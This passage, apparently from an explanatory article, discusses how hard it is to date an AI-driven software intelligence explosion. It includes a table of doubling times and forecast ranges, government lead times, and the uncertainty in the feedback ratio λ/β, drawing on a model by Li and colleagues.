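Real observers also learn of improvements only afterwards, from papers and product releases, some of which contain mistakes. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. Counting manuscripts would also exaggerate the number of separate advances, because the 722 fell into 372 families of related results.

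Even an observer who was sure an explosion was underway couldn't pin down its date. One might expect forecasts to become more precise as the event gets closer. In absolute terms they do, but the uncertainty remains just as large relative to the time left:

| Expected time for the next doubling | Expected time left | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 19 months | 9.7 to 32 months |
| 1 month | 4.2 months | 2.1 to 7.1 months |
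| 1 week | 4.2 weeks | 2.1 to 7.1 weeks |

This happens because the wait for the next doubling makes up about a quarter of the expected time left and is as unpredictable, relative to its length, as the first wait was. After that doubling, all the later waits are shorter by the same factor. The process looks the same as before, only faster, so having watched it for longer doesn't help.

That makes slow responses risky. If governments need twelve months to put a safety measure in place and want to be 95% sure of finishing before the singularity, they have to start while a doubling still takes at least 5.6 months, according to Li and colleagues' formula. In the example above, the first doubling takes only 4.5 months, so they would be too late from the beginning.

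All these ranges assume that the strength of the feedback is known, which it isn't. To illustrate the effect of this uncertainty, Li and colleagues used one published range, about 0.7 to 2.1, for λ/β, the ratio that has to exceed 1 for software progress to accelerate by itself. They calculate a 74% chance that the ratio is above 1. If it is, the median wait is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7% chance that it exceeds ten. The average wait is infinite, because a ratio just above 1 still leads to an explosion but can take almost any length of time to do so.
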